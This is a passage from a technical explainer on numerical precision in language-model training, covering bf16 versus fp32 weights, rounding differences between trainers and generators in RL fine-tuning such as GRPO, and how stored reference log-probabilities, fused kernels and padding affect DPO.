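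Sharding divides these totals by the number of GPUs, so fp32 masters add much less memory per GPU on 64 GPUs than on four. For a 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, PyTorch measured 25.7 gigabytes of allocated memory with fp32 masters and 16.2 with bf16 throughout. After 1,000 steps of training on Wikipedia text, the final loss was 3.09 with fp32 masters and 3.12 with bf16, and the average loss over the run was 2.78 and 2.90, respectively. PyTorch concludes that the saving does not sacrifice convergence. That may hold for this run, although bf16 was slightly worse on both measures. The post does not give the learning rate, and a good result at a typical fine-tuning rate would be little evidence of how bf16 performs in DPO at a rate 20 or 40 times lower.

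Stochastic rounding avoids the problem without storing master weights. It rounds to one of the two neighboring bf16 values at random, with the nearer one more likely, so that the result is correct on average, whereas ordinary rounding always picks the nearest value. For a weight of 0.02 and a step of 0.0000005, the gap between neighboring bf16 values is 0.000122, so the weight has a 0.4 percent chance of moving by a whole gap. Over 1,000 equal steps, it should move about four gaps, give or take two. Each weight is therefore noisy, whereas an fp32 master would record nearly the exact sum.

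Sharding suits this method. At ZeRO stage 3, only one GPU updates each slice of the weights, so it makes the random choice once and the others receive the result. In plain data parallelism, all the GPUs would have to draw the same random numbers to keep their copies of the model identical.

### Why splitting a matrix product changes the rounding

Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. Suppose those products are 1, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001. A single GPU typically adds them in fp32, gets 1.005 and rounds to the nearest bf16 value, 1.0078. If two GPUs add two products each and round their partial sums to bf16, the first rounds 1.003 to 1 and the second gets 0.002. Those partial sums add up to 1.002, which rounds to 1, one bf16 step below the single-GPU result.

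Whether tensor parallelism splits sums in this way depends on how it divides each weight matrix. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) distinguish two methods in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. If each GPU takes some of the columns, it computes complete entries of the output, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect the order of addition. When the matrix is divided by rows instead, each GPU computes only part of every entry, and the GPUs have to add their parts together. In the models they examined, each transformer layer has two matrix products divided by rows, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the feed-forward block.

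ZeRO and FSDP do not split individual matrix products across GPUs, so they do not cause this error in the forward pass. They do sum gradients across GPUs, and the order of that sum can depend on the number of GPUs. NVIDIA's library does this sum in fp32 by default, which keeps the differences tiny.

### How far the probabilities moved

Zhang and colleagues ran four models on the same prompts with the same random seed, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. Qwen3-8B produced 12 different answers to each problem from the AIME 2024 math competition, one for each combination. The table shows how much the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens varied on the same problems. The researchers took the largest difference among all the combinations at each position, then averaged over positions.

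| Model | Standard kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Tree-based kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B (no single-GPU runs) | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |

Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, so most of the remaining difference in the middle column probably comes from the number of GPUs. The figures are changes in probability. For a token with a probability of 0.5, a change of 0.01 moves the log-probability by about 0.02. Each figure is the maximum over as many as 12 combinations, so two combinations typically differ by less.

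Changing only the number of GPUs also shifted Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by over 4 percentage points. The test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues developed the tree-based kernels, which add the pieces of each sum in fixed pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For a sum of eight pieces, one GPU performs all seven additions. If two GPUs share the work, each adds four pieces in the same pattern, and a final addition combines their results. The additions are identical either way, so the results match to the last bit.

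### Whether training outcomes moved too

Reinforcement learning often combines the two kinds of sharding, because the generator runs fastest with tensor parallelism while the trainer uses FSDP. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on grade-school math problems. The generator split its matrix products across four GPUs, but the trainer did not. Final accuracy was 0.60 with standard kernels, 0.68 with batch-invariant kernels and 0.73 with tree-based kernels.

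The methods rank as expected if the mismatch does harm, but the evaluation used only 64 questions. The rise from 0.68 to 0.73 due to tree-based addition amounts to about three questions. Even the difference between 0.60 and 0.73 is only about one and a half times its standard error, if each question counts as an independent trial. The paper reports one final score per method, which is weak evidence of a gain given how much seeds mattered in the rebuild of OpenAI's summarization work. To match the two programs, the researchers also gave them the same attention code, so some of the improvement over standard kernels may come from that change rather than the order of addition.

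DPO should be less sensitive, because much of the error cancels in the margin as long as the policy and reference model use the same split.

Making results identical also slows generation and training. For Qwen3-8B on four GPUs, Zhang and colleagues' method made text generation 22 to 63 percent slower. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) reports that forcing the trainer and generator to add numbers in the same order can reduce training throughput by up to 91 percent, partly because it requires turning off some kinds of parallelism. One of these splits a long answer according to its final length, which is unknown during generation. Matching results are also not necessarily accurate. In a mixture-of-experts model with its experts spread over two to eight GPUs, rounding at each GPU made the average error of the combined sum 1.25 to 1.44 times as large as rounding once at the end.

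### Sharding the reference model

DPO has a second model to shard, the reference model. It needs no gradients or optimizer state, so in bf16 it takes 2 bytes per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model at stage 3, that is 3.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. The software has to gather the reference model's weights before each layer, just as it does for the policy. Code that reads a weight at any other time may find only the local slice or an empty placeholder. Creating the reference by copying a policy that is already sharded is therefore risky, and loading both from the same file is safer.

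A wrongly gathered weight will often crash the program because its shape does not fit. If the program still runs, the first DPO loss should differ from 0.693. Missing master weights do not affect the first loss, because the program computes it before any update. With this fault, the loss starts at 0.693 and may then hardly move, which is easy to mistake for a learning rate that is too low. Printing the number format of the optimizer's weights after sharding distinguishes the two causes.

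## Precision differences between training and text generation

In online preference optimization, the model being trained (the policy) generates the answers it is trained on. The training program (the trainer) holds the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. Generating an answer requires running the model once for each new token, so engineers usually use a separate program built for that (the generator), such as vLLM or SGLang, and send it new weights as training proceeds.

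The training and generation programs compute the same function but round differently. One may use fp32 and the other bf16. Even if both use bf16, they may run different kernels, add numbers in a different order (for example, because the model is split across GPUs), or round at different points. Suppose a layer multiplies 1.003 by 1.5. If one program rounds 1.003 to bf16 first, it gets 1, and the product is 1.5. If the other keeps fp32 until the end, it gets 1.5045, which rounds to 1.5078 in bf16. Later layers then start from slightly different numbers.

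As a result, the trainer and generator assign different probabilities to the same token under the same weights, which is called training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The generator, which always picked its most likely token, wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs nearly agreed at most positions, but after "states" the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by a blank line. In a training run with a smaller Qwen model, the average difference in log-probability stayed small, but the largest difference in a batch could come close to 1.0, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

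### How a ratio of 1 drifts

PPO and GRPO divide a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If the lower number comes from the generator, the ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}}.$$

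*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first factor the update ratio and the second the mismatch ratio. Before the first update on a batch, the current and old weights are identical, so the update ratio is 1. The whole ratio should be 1 too, but it equals $e^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the trainer's log-probability minus the generator's. A $\delta$ of 0.01 gives a harmless ratio of 1.01, but a $\delta$ of 0.25 gives 1.28, which exceeds PPO's usual limit of 1.2.

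Rare tokens have larger errors. If rounding changes each logit $z_v$ by a small amount $\delta z_v$, the log-probability of token $a$ changes by about

$$\delta z_a - \sum_v \pi(v)\, \delta z_v.$$

The sum is a probability-weighted average over the vocabulary. If only the logit of token $a$ is wrong, by 0.06, most of the error cancels when the token has a probability of 0.99, leaving 0.0006. When the token has a probability of 0.01, almost all of the error remains.

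Some algorithms multiply the token ratios to get one ratio for the whole answer. The table shows how far that product can move from 1 when each token has an error of 0.01 and the weights have not changed.

| Answer length | Typical ratio if the errors have random signs | Ratio if all errors are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0.84 or 1.19 | 20 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.73 or 1.37 | 22,000 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.41 or 2.4 | 6 × 10³⁴ |

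Real errors fall between the two cases. Even if the errors had random signs, about half of all unchanged 1,000-token answers would have a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2.

Many systems recompute the old probability in the trainer instead of taking it from the generator. The mismatch ratio then no longer appears in the loss, and the ratio of new to old probability starts at exactly 1. But the answers still come from the generator's slightly different policy, so the gradient is an average over the wrong distribution of answers.

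### Seven configurations in TRL

Hugging Face investigated a failure of this kind in April 2026, while testing a new version of GRPO in TRL. The team used the same short-answer test that exposed the problem with bf16 weights. A working algorithm should solve it within 100 steps, but GRPO did not when run with the default fp32 weights and fp32 computation. The team then varied the learning rate and the formats of the stored weights, the trainer's computation and the generator.

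| Stored weights | Trainer computes in | Generator | Learning rate | Learned the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.000001 | yes |
| fp32 | fp32 | bf16 | 0.000001 | no |
| fp32 | fp32 | fp32 | 0.000001 | yes |
| fp32 | fp32 | bf16 | 0.00001 | yes |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.000001 | no |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.00001 | yes |
| fp16 | fp16 | fp16 | 0.000001 | yes |

Surprisingly, the model learns less in the second row than in the first, even though the trainer computes more precisely. Average answer length fell from 109 tokens to 20 with bf16 computation, but only from 101 to 96 with fp32.

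To find out why, the team ran an extra bf16 pass through the trainer's current weights at every step. This separated real changes in the policy from the effect of computing in fp32 instead of bf16. The difference in precision changed a token's log-probability by 0.076 on average and by as much as 3.05. The effect was about 50 times as large for very unlikely tokens as for common ones.

TRL took the old probabilities from the generator, so this error entered the ratio. PPO clips the loss when a token has a positive advantage and a ratio above 1.2, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.8, and the token then contributes no gradient. Clipping is meant to stop further updates to tokens whose probabilities have already changed enough, but here it also stopped updates to tokens whose probabilities had not changed at all. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping. At the third step, when the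 policy had barely changed, the loss clipped 13.5 percent of tokens with fp32 computation and 1.0 percent with bf16.

Two interventions support this explanation. In one, the team kept the fp32 gradient but computed the ratio from the extra bf16 pass, and the model learned the task. In the other, the team left the rounding error in the ratio but raised the clipping constant $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 10, so that almost no token reached the limit, and the model also learned the task. The second result also counts against the team's earlier theory that the error harmed training by giving good and bad answers the wrong weights, because those wrong weights were still present.

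Losing the gradient for about one token in seven would normally slow training rather than stop it. Hugging Face attributes the stall to a feedback loop in which a policy that hardly improves keeps generating the same kind of answer, so the next batch loses its gradient in the same way. That is plausible, but the runs lasted only 100 steps, which is too short to tell a permanent stall from very slow learning.

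### The bf16 row that does not fit

Hugging Face concludes from the table that training fails exactly when the trainer and generator use different effective precisions and the learning rate is too low to overcome the difference. The fifth row contradicts this, because training fails even though the trainer and generator both compute in bf16. The first row also uses bf16 for both, and differs from the fifth only in the format of the stored weights.

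The half-spacing rule explains the failure better. With weights stored in bf16, an Adam step can change only about 2 percent of them at a learning rate of 0.000001, but about 14 percent at 0.00001, where training works. The rule also fits the fp16 run in the last row. Neighboring fp16 values are eight times closer together than bf16 values, so a step at 0.000001 in fp16 can change about as many weights as a step at 0.00001 in bf16. This assumes the fp16 run kept no fp32 copy of its weights.

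An appendix to the study lists bf16 weight storage as a separate kind of failure, so the mistake is in the summary rather than the analysis. The mistake matters because the two failures look alike. Both leave the reward flat at a learning rate of 0.000001, and raising the rate to 0.00001 fixes both. The fraction of clipped tokens in the first few steps should tell them apart, since PPO has nothing to clip if the weights cannot move.

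### Training in fp16

Qi, Liu and colleagues (October 2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, proposed fixing the mismatch by using fp16 in both programs. They first measured the mismatch without any training. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of competition problems, and the trainer then scored the same answers. With bf16, the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for a whole answer grew with the answer's length. With fp16, the difference was about 24 times smaller. The finer spacing of fp16 directly accounts for only a factor of eight, so the rest presumably comes from how errors build up across layers and tokens.

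The format made little difference to how well the untrained model solved problems. On AIME 2024 it scored 29.9 percent in bf16, 30.9 percent in fp16 and 28.4 percent in fp32. An ordinary benchmark would therefore not predict what happened in training.

For the training test, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 math problems that the model already solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Because the model could solve every problem, a sound algorithm should approach 100 percent training accuracy. The table shows the highest training accuracy in two software frameworks.

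| Format and algorithm | verl | Oat | Later collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, GRPO | 73% | 84% | yes |
| bf16, GRPO with a per-token correction | 82% | 88% | yes |

A third bf16 method, which discards answers with an extreme importance ratio over the whole answer, did not collapse. It learned slowly and peaked at 95 percent, with 34 percent on AIME 2024. In fp16, a plain policy gradient with an importance ratio but no variance correction reached 99 percent, with 39 percent on AIME. Fp16 also did better with a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model, a Llama-based model and a LoRA run.

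When Qi and colleagues switched from bf16 to fp16, the algorithms they compared became almost indistinguishable. Much of the ranking in bf16 had reflected how well each algorithm tolerated rounding error. Researchers who compared the same algorithms only in bf16 could easily have credited the difference to the algorithms' loss functions.

The study also found that training can be stable when the trainer and generator use different formats. With a bf16 trainer, changing the generator from bf16 to fp32 made training fully stable, but generation became almost three times slower, so this is not a practical fix. The fp16 format has a different drawback. Small gradients can round to zero, so the software has to multiply the loss by a large number before the backward pass and divide the gradients by it afterward.

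### Corrections that keep bf16

Truncated importance sampling leaves the mismatch in place and reweights the tokens. Feng Yao and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2025. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},\ C\right).$$

If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.02, the generator writes that token five times as often as the trainer would, so the correction gives its gradient a weight of one fifth. If the probabilities were swapped, the weight would be 5, and a limit of $C = 2$ would reduce it to 2. Without the limit, a few tokens could dominate the update. Adding the correction to GRPO requires an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25 percent to training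 compute.

The per-token weight corrects the probability of the next token but not the probability of having reached that point in the answer. A whole-answer ratio corrects both, but it is very noisy for long answers.

Studies disagree on how well the per-token version works. In the fp16 study, it delayed collapse but did not prevent it. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it was the only correction they tried that prevented collapse in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zhong and colleagues got their best results by combining it with a rule that rejects whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch.

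Part of the disagreement may come from how old the generator's weights are. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on number puzzles for 40 steps and created the two kinds of mismatch separately. In one setting, the generator had current weights but computed in an 8-bit format, and in the other, it computed in bf16 but kept the initial weights throughout.

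| Method | Accuracy with an 8-bit generator | Accuracy with an outdated generator |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |

Training without either mismatch reached 46.5 percent. Score centering subtracts the average gradient direction that the generator's choices would produce regardless of reward. It recovered everything lost to 8-bit rounding but did worse than importance sampling with outdated weights. The test set had only 64 problems, but the differences between the two columns are large. The fp16 study took four gradient steps per batch and *Beyond Precision* took one, so the correction also had to handle different amounts of outdated data in the two studies.

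Another remedy is to compute the output layer in fp32, as MiniMax did for its 2025 reasoning model, MiniMax-M1. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a logit of that size by up to 0.0625. Converting the logits to fp32 afterward does not restore the lost digits, so the layer itself has to produce fp32 output. This cannot remove errors from earlier layers, and Qi and colleagues report that others had found it insufficient to prevent collapse.

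Mixture-of-experts models have an additional problem because a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts at the cutoff have scores of 0.3012 and 0.3010, a tiny rounding difference can make the trainer and the generator choose different ones. The token then passes through different weights, which makes the error much larger. Routing replay records the generator's choices and makes the trainer use the same experts. According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026), this reduces the disagreements and stabilizes training. It does not correct rounding differences inside the experts or in the rest of the network.

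### Rounding or optimization

*Beyond Precision* disputes that number formats are the root of the problem. Its runs collapsed after about 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, and fp16 runs collapsed in much the same way as bf16 runs. Lowering the rate to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch small for far longer. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is part of an unstable optimization process and grows with the noise in the gradient.

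They propose a learning-rate schedule based on answer length. In their runs, the average answer jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 well before the collapse. The schedule starts reducing the learning rate at 1.8 times the step number of this jump, halving it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. This stabilized both models they tested, including in fp16. For the 4-billion-parameter model, starting the reduction at step 125 or 204 worked, but starting at step 250 did not. The factor of 1.8 is based on only these two models, so it may not suit others.

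Answer length is worth monitoring because a theorem in the paper bounds the error in the gradient by a constant times the square of the length. Answers three to four times as long therefore raise the bound by a factor of 9 to 16, though the actual error may grow much more slowly than the bound.

If a lower learning rate prevents collapse, rounding may still have contributed to the problem, because smaller steps limit the damage from almost any error in the gradient. Separating the two explanations requires removing the mismatch without changing the learning rate. Zhong and colleagues did this by building a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They compared it with vLLM in training runs that used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without a probability ratio or clipping.

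With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with the matching generator kept improving and reached 0.534. Training a smaller dense model was also stable with the matching generator and unstable with vLLM. With GRPO, runs using the matching generator stayed stable across three random seeds, whereas vLLM runs deteriorated whether the old probabilities came from the trainer or the generator.

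These results show that mismatch alone can make an otherwise stable run fail. They also show that mismatch can do harm without phantom clipping, since REINFORCE does not clip. The TRL explanation still holds for TRL's own test, where the trainer computed in fp32, the ratio used the generator's probabilities, and the reward stalled instead of collapsing.

Ke and colleagues add that the average size of the mismatch poorly predicts whether training will fail. They ran the trainer and the generator each with and without compilation, which fuses operations and keeps more intermediate results in fp32. Training was stable when both programs or neither were compiled, but collapsed when only one was. Higher precision was therefore not necessary for stable training, as long as the two programs rounded in similar places.

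They then changed only the trainer's rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text. Keeping its intermediate results in fp32, as the generator did, prevented collapse in all four Qwen-family models they trained. But the change reduced the mismatch by only 22, 9 and 3 percent in the three models where they measured it before training. The old probabilities came from the trainer in these runs, so every ratio of new to old probabilities started at 1. Rounding errors in the rotary embedding may distort the gradient more than errors of the same size elsewhere, but the experiments do not establish why.

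Studies disagree about whether mismatch is fixed or growing partly because they measured it at different points. Li and colleagues found that the numerical part stayed roughly constant, but they measured short runs that had not collapsed. The fp16 study and *Beyond Precision* report that mismatch rose as runs approached failure. *Beyond Precision* also defines its measure as a sum over tokens, which can rise simply because answers get longer. Gao and Gao found that a lower learning rate makes the generator's rounded weights fall further behind the trainer's master weights, a side effect this sum does not capture.

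Collapse in these runs seems to have required both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it. Removing the mismatch was enough to prevent collapse in Zhong and Ke's runs, and making the updates smaller was enough in *Beyond Precision*. Nobody in these studies used a bit-identical generator and raised the learning rate until training failed, which would show how much instability remains without any mismatch. The conflicting fp16 results also remain unexplained, because the two studies used different models, data and numbers of updates per batch.

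### Learned reward models and offline DPO

Most of this evidence comes from math problems and puzzles with automatically checked answers, and the TRL test simply counted tokens. RLHF with a learned reward model has the same two programs and the same ratios, so the same mechanism applies, but its effects may be less severe. Chat answers are often much shorter than 8,000-token solutions, and RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which can limit how far a bad update moves the policy. *Beyond Precision* set this penalty to zero.

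A learned reward model also introduces rounding error. A score of 0 or 1 for a wrong or right answer is exact in bf16, but bf16 values between 2 and 4 are spaced 0.016 apart. If a reward model returns bf16 scores in that range and the scores for a group of similar answers differ by only 0.02, rounding can make some scores equal and widen the gaps between others. GRPO then divides by the group's small standard deviation, which turns the distorted gaps into advantages of normal size. Precision differences can also distort the KL penalty if the policy's log-probabilities come from the generator and the reference model's come from the trainer. A same-sign error of 0.01 per token adds 3 to the apparent divergence of a 300-token answer, which is half the target of 6 in OpenAI's 2019 program.

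Failure may also be harder to notice with a learned reward, which can keep rising while the answers get worse, as it did in the two failed seeds of the TL;DR rebuild. In math training with checked answers, the reward falls when the policy starts to fail.

Offline DPO does not generate text during training, so its loss has no training-inference ratio. Hugging Face argues that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning tolerate precision differences because their losses have no clipping and their data do not depend on the current policy. Both reasons also apply to offline DPO, because its sigmoid changes a pair's weight gradually and a bad update does not produce worse training data for the next step.

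The failure with bf16 weights also occurs in DPO, and DPO's lower learning rates make it worse. In online versions of DPO, a generator writes the answers, so rounding can affect which answers enter the dataset, but the loss uses only the trainer's probabilities. In every case, users will receive answers from a generator whose probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's.

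## Fused kernels, padding and stored reference log-probabilities

Offline DPO has no separate generator, but its log-probabilities still depend on how the training program computes them. With the same weights, an answer can get slightly different log-probabilities in different batches. This does little harm when the policy and the reference model process the same batch with the same code, because most of their rounding errors cancel in the margin $u$. Several ways of saving memory or time prevent some of that cancellation.

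### Order of addition

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Starting from the right, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

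Padding can also change the order of addition. Kernels usually add long lists in blocks and then add the block totals. With blocks of two, the list 0.4, 0.4, 100 gives block totals of 0.8 and 100, which add up to 100.8 and round to 101. If padding puts a zero in front, the block boundaries shift and the blocks become (0, 0.4) and (0.4, 100). The second block adds up to 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the first block's 0.4 gives 100.4 again, so the final total also rounds to 100.

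Attention kernels add over the positions in a text, so both padding and sequence length can affect their sums in this way. Most kernels keep running totals in fp32, where the differences are tiny, but they can still change which way a result rounds when the kernel writes it in bf16. One bf16 step is 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the value. The effect on a final score can still be small, as it was when Huang and colleagues moved the padding in their reward model.

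### How batch size changes the order

In "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", Horace He argues that varying results in a language model's forward pass don't come from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers believe. The forward pass normally contains no operation that depends on which core finishes first. When he multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical.

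The order in which a GPU adds numbers can change with the batch size. A matrix multiplication kernel divides its output into tiles and normally gives each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in it. An output of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy every core on a large GPU. The software may then split each sum between several cores and add the partial sums afterward. A larger batch has more rows and therefore more tiles, so each sum can stay on one core. For very small batches, the software may also choose a different hardware instruction, which may add numbers in another order.

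Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the kernels use one tile size and one instruction throughout. Attention during text generation is harder, because the kernel often has to split a long sum over earlier tokens. The lab's kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so a sum over 1,000 positions always has three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

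To measure the effect, the company gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and always took the most likely next token. With standard kernels, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the batch-invariant kernels increased generation time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on these kernels.

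DPO scores existing text, so a more comparable test is the one in *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), a paper on reading long inputs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the answer options for 225 questions about novels, with either one or eight sequences per batch. The option scores differed between the two setups by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, while repeating a run with the same batch shape changed nothing. The batch shape changed five or six of the model's answers, depending on how the researchers read them out, but some changes were to right answers and others to wrong ones, so their effects on accuracy mostly canceled out.

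*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that token probabilities varied more with small batches than with large ones, and most in low-precision formats. It suggests this is because small batches may need more sequential steps, each of which adds rounding error.

Fixing the batch shape does not make a whole training run repeatable. FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, often adds gradients in whatever order the cores finish. Two DPO runs with the same seed and the same batches can therefore get slightly different gradients. Some versions of FlashAttention avoid this but do 40 percent more arithmetic.

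### Storing the reference log-probabilities

The reference model normally stays fixed during DPO, so a program can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. The open-instruct training script described in Ai2's guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* computes them for the whole dataset, removes the reference model from memory and then starts training. TRL offers the same option but leaves it off by default. Hugging Face notes that this pass can use a larger batch than training, which saves time.

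Stored reference log-probabilities come from a different batch than the one the policy processes later, so the two models no longer share all their rounding errors. Using the same batch size does not solve this, because TRL shuffles the pairs for training and an answer will probably have different neighbors and padding than it had in the scoring pass. The policy then starts with a margin slightly above or below zero, even though its weights are identical to the reference model's.

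The table estimates the effect for a pair with answers of 300 and 200 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$. The estimates for a different batch shape or attention kernel assume random errors of 0.01 per token. The precision estimate uses 0.076, the average change Hugging Face measured between fp32 and bf16 computation in its GRPO test. The dropout estimate assumes that random deletions lower every token's log-probability by 0.02 and that the longer answer is preferred in 60 percent of pairs.

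| Reference pass compared with training | Starting margin | Starting gradient weight | Average first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6931 |
| Different batch shape or attention kernel | about ±0.02 | 0.494 or 0.506 | 0.6932 |
| fp32 instead of bf16 | about ±0.17 | 0.458 or 0.542 | 0.697 |
| No dropout, but dropout in training | −0.2 if the preferred answer is longer, +0.2 if it is shorter | 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.718 |

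These are estimates, since neither Ai2 nor Hugging Face publishes measured starting margins for stored values.

An error in a pair's stored log-probabilities recurs every time training uses that pair. If the errors are random, some pairs get slightly too much weight and others slightly too little, regardless of their content. The dropout error is worse because it depends on answer length. Pairs with a longer preferred answer get extra weight, which pushes the policy toward long answers. Leaving dropout on only in the scoring pass has the opposite effect and also stores one random dropout draw for the whole run. TRL turns dropout off in both models by default.

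Ai2's script is less affected by errors that grow with response length, because its default loss averages log-probabilities over tokens. If an error lowers every token's log-probability by 0.02, the averages for both answers fall by 0.02 and the difference between them stays the same.

Changing the text after the scoring pass can cause much larger errors. If someone edits the chat template or shortens the length limit but reuses the old file, the stored log-probabilities belong to different sequences from the ones used in training. This mistake can show up in the loss at the first training step.

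### Checking the margin at step 0

TRL normally logs every ten steps, so the first loss it prints is an average over ten steps. Turning on `logging_first_step` makes it also log the first step, where the loss should be the usual 0.6931 and `rewards/margins` should be 0 if the policy and reference models match.

The logged accuracy should also be 0, which can look alarming. Hugging Face defines `rewards/accuracies` as the share of pairs whose preferred answer has the higher reward, so a tie does not count. If small random errors break the ties, about half the pairs will count as correct even though the policy has learned nothing. An accuracy near 0.5 at this point indicates a mismatch that may be too small to see in the loss.

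A more informative test is to run the untrained policy on about 1,000 pairs with the exact training settings and save each pair's margin. If the margins have a standard deviation of 0.02, random errors should leave their average within about 0.001 of zero. An average of 0.01 would point to a systematic error. Plotting the margins against the difference in length between the two answers can also reveal a length-dependent error, which can average to zero when preferred answers are longer about as often as they are shorter.

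If the margins are not zero, the next step is to run the reference model on the same batches alongside the policy. If the margins then fall to zero, the problem lies in the stored values. Changing the batch shape, attention kernel, precision and dropout one at a time should identify the cause.

### Fused preference losses

For eight pairs of 1,024-token sequences and Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a model's output layer produces 2.1 billion logits. They take 4.2 gigabytes in bf16 or 8.4 in fp32, not counting gradients. DPO needs only one log-probability for each answer token, so nearly all of this memory holds intermediate results.

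A fused preference loss avoids storing all the logits at once. It takes a small chunk of the batch, such as one pair, and computes the logits, log-probabilities, loss and gradient, then discards the logits before moving to the next chunk. With one pair per chunk, the logits in this example need an eighth of the memory. DPO's loss for one pair does not depend on the other pairs, so in exact arithmetic the result is the same as processing the whole batch at once.

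Rounding can still differ in two ways. A chunk has fewer rows than the full batch, so the matrix multiplication may add terms in a different order. The program also sums the output layer's gradient across chunks. If it keeps the running total in bf16, it loses small contributions, just as bf16 weights lose small optimizer steps. An fp32 total avoids most of this loss.

*Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai et al., 2024) presents a widely used library of fused kernels. The work it lists includes convergence tests and a precision improvement to the fused output layer and cross-entropy loss, which is the loss for supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face says the library reduces memory use by 60 percent and raises multi-GPU throughput by 20 percent. But neither Hugging Face's DPO documentation nor Ai2's compares loss curves or final scores with and without Liger, so neither shows how the library affects a trained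 DPO model.

TRL does not allow its Liger loss to be combined with stored reference log-probabilities. The reference model therefore has to run during training, which uses more memory but lets it share the policy's kernels and batch. Ai2's script supports both stored values and Liger kernels, so its users should check that the scoring pass and training use the same kernels.

### Padding-free training

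Padding-free training joins all the sequences in a batch into one long row. Four sequences of 150, 300, 400 and 1,000 tokens fill 1,850 positions, instead of 4,000 with padding. TRL supports this only with FlashAttention 2 or 3, which can process the joined row efficiently.

The attention kernel must be given the position where each sequence begins. Otherwise, tokens could attend to an unrelated example earlier in the row, and an answer's log-probability would depend on that example. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the software can compute the boundaries in advance or infer them from the position IDs. Hugging Face keeps the second method because other libraries, including TRL, depend on it.

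Joining sequences also affects the step that matches each output with the token it predicts. Deleting the first column of tokens removes the first token of every sequence in a padded batch, but only the first token of the first sequence in a joined row. TRL now moves the first token in each row to the end instead, so the same code works for both layouts.

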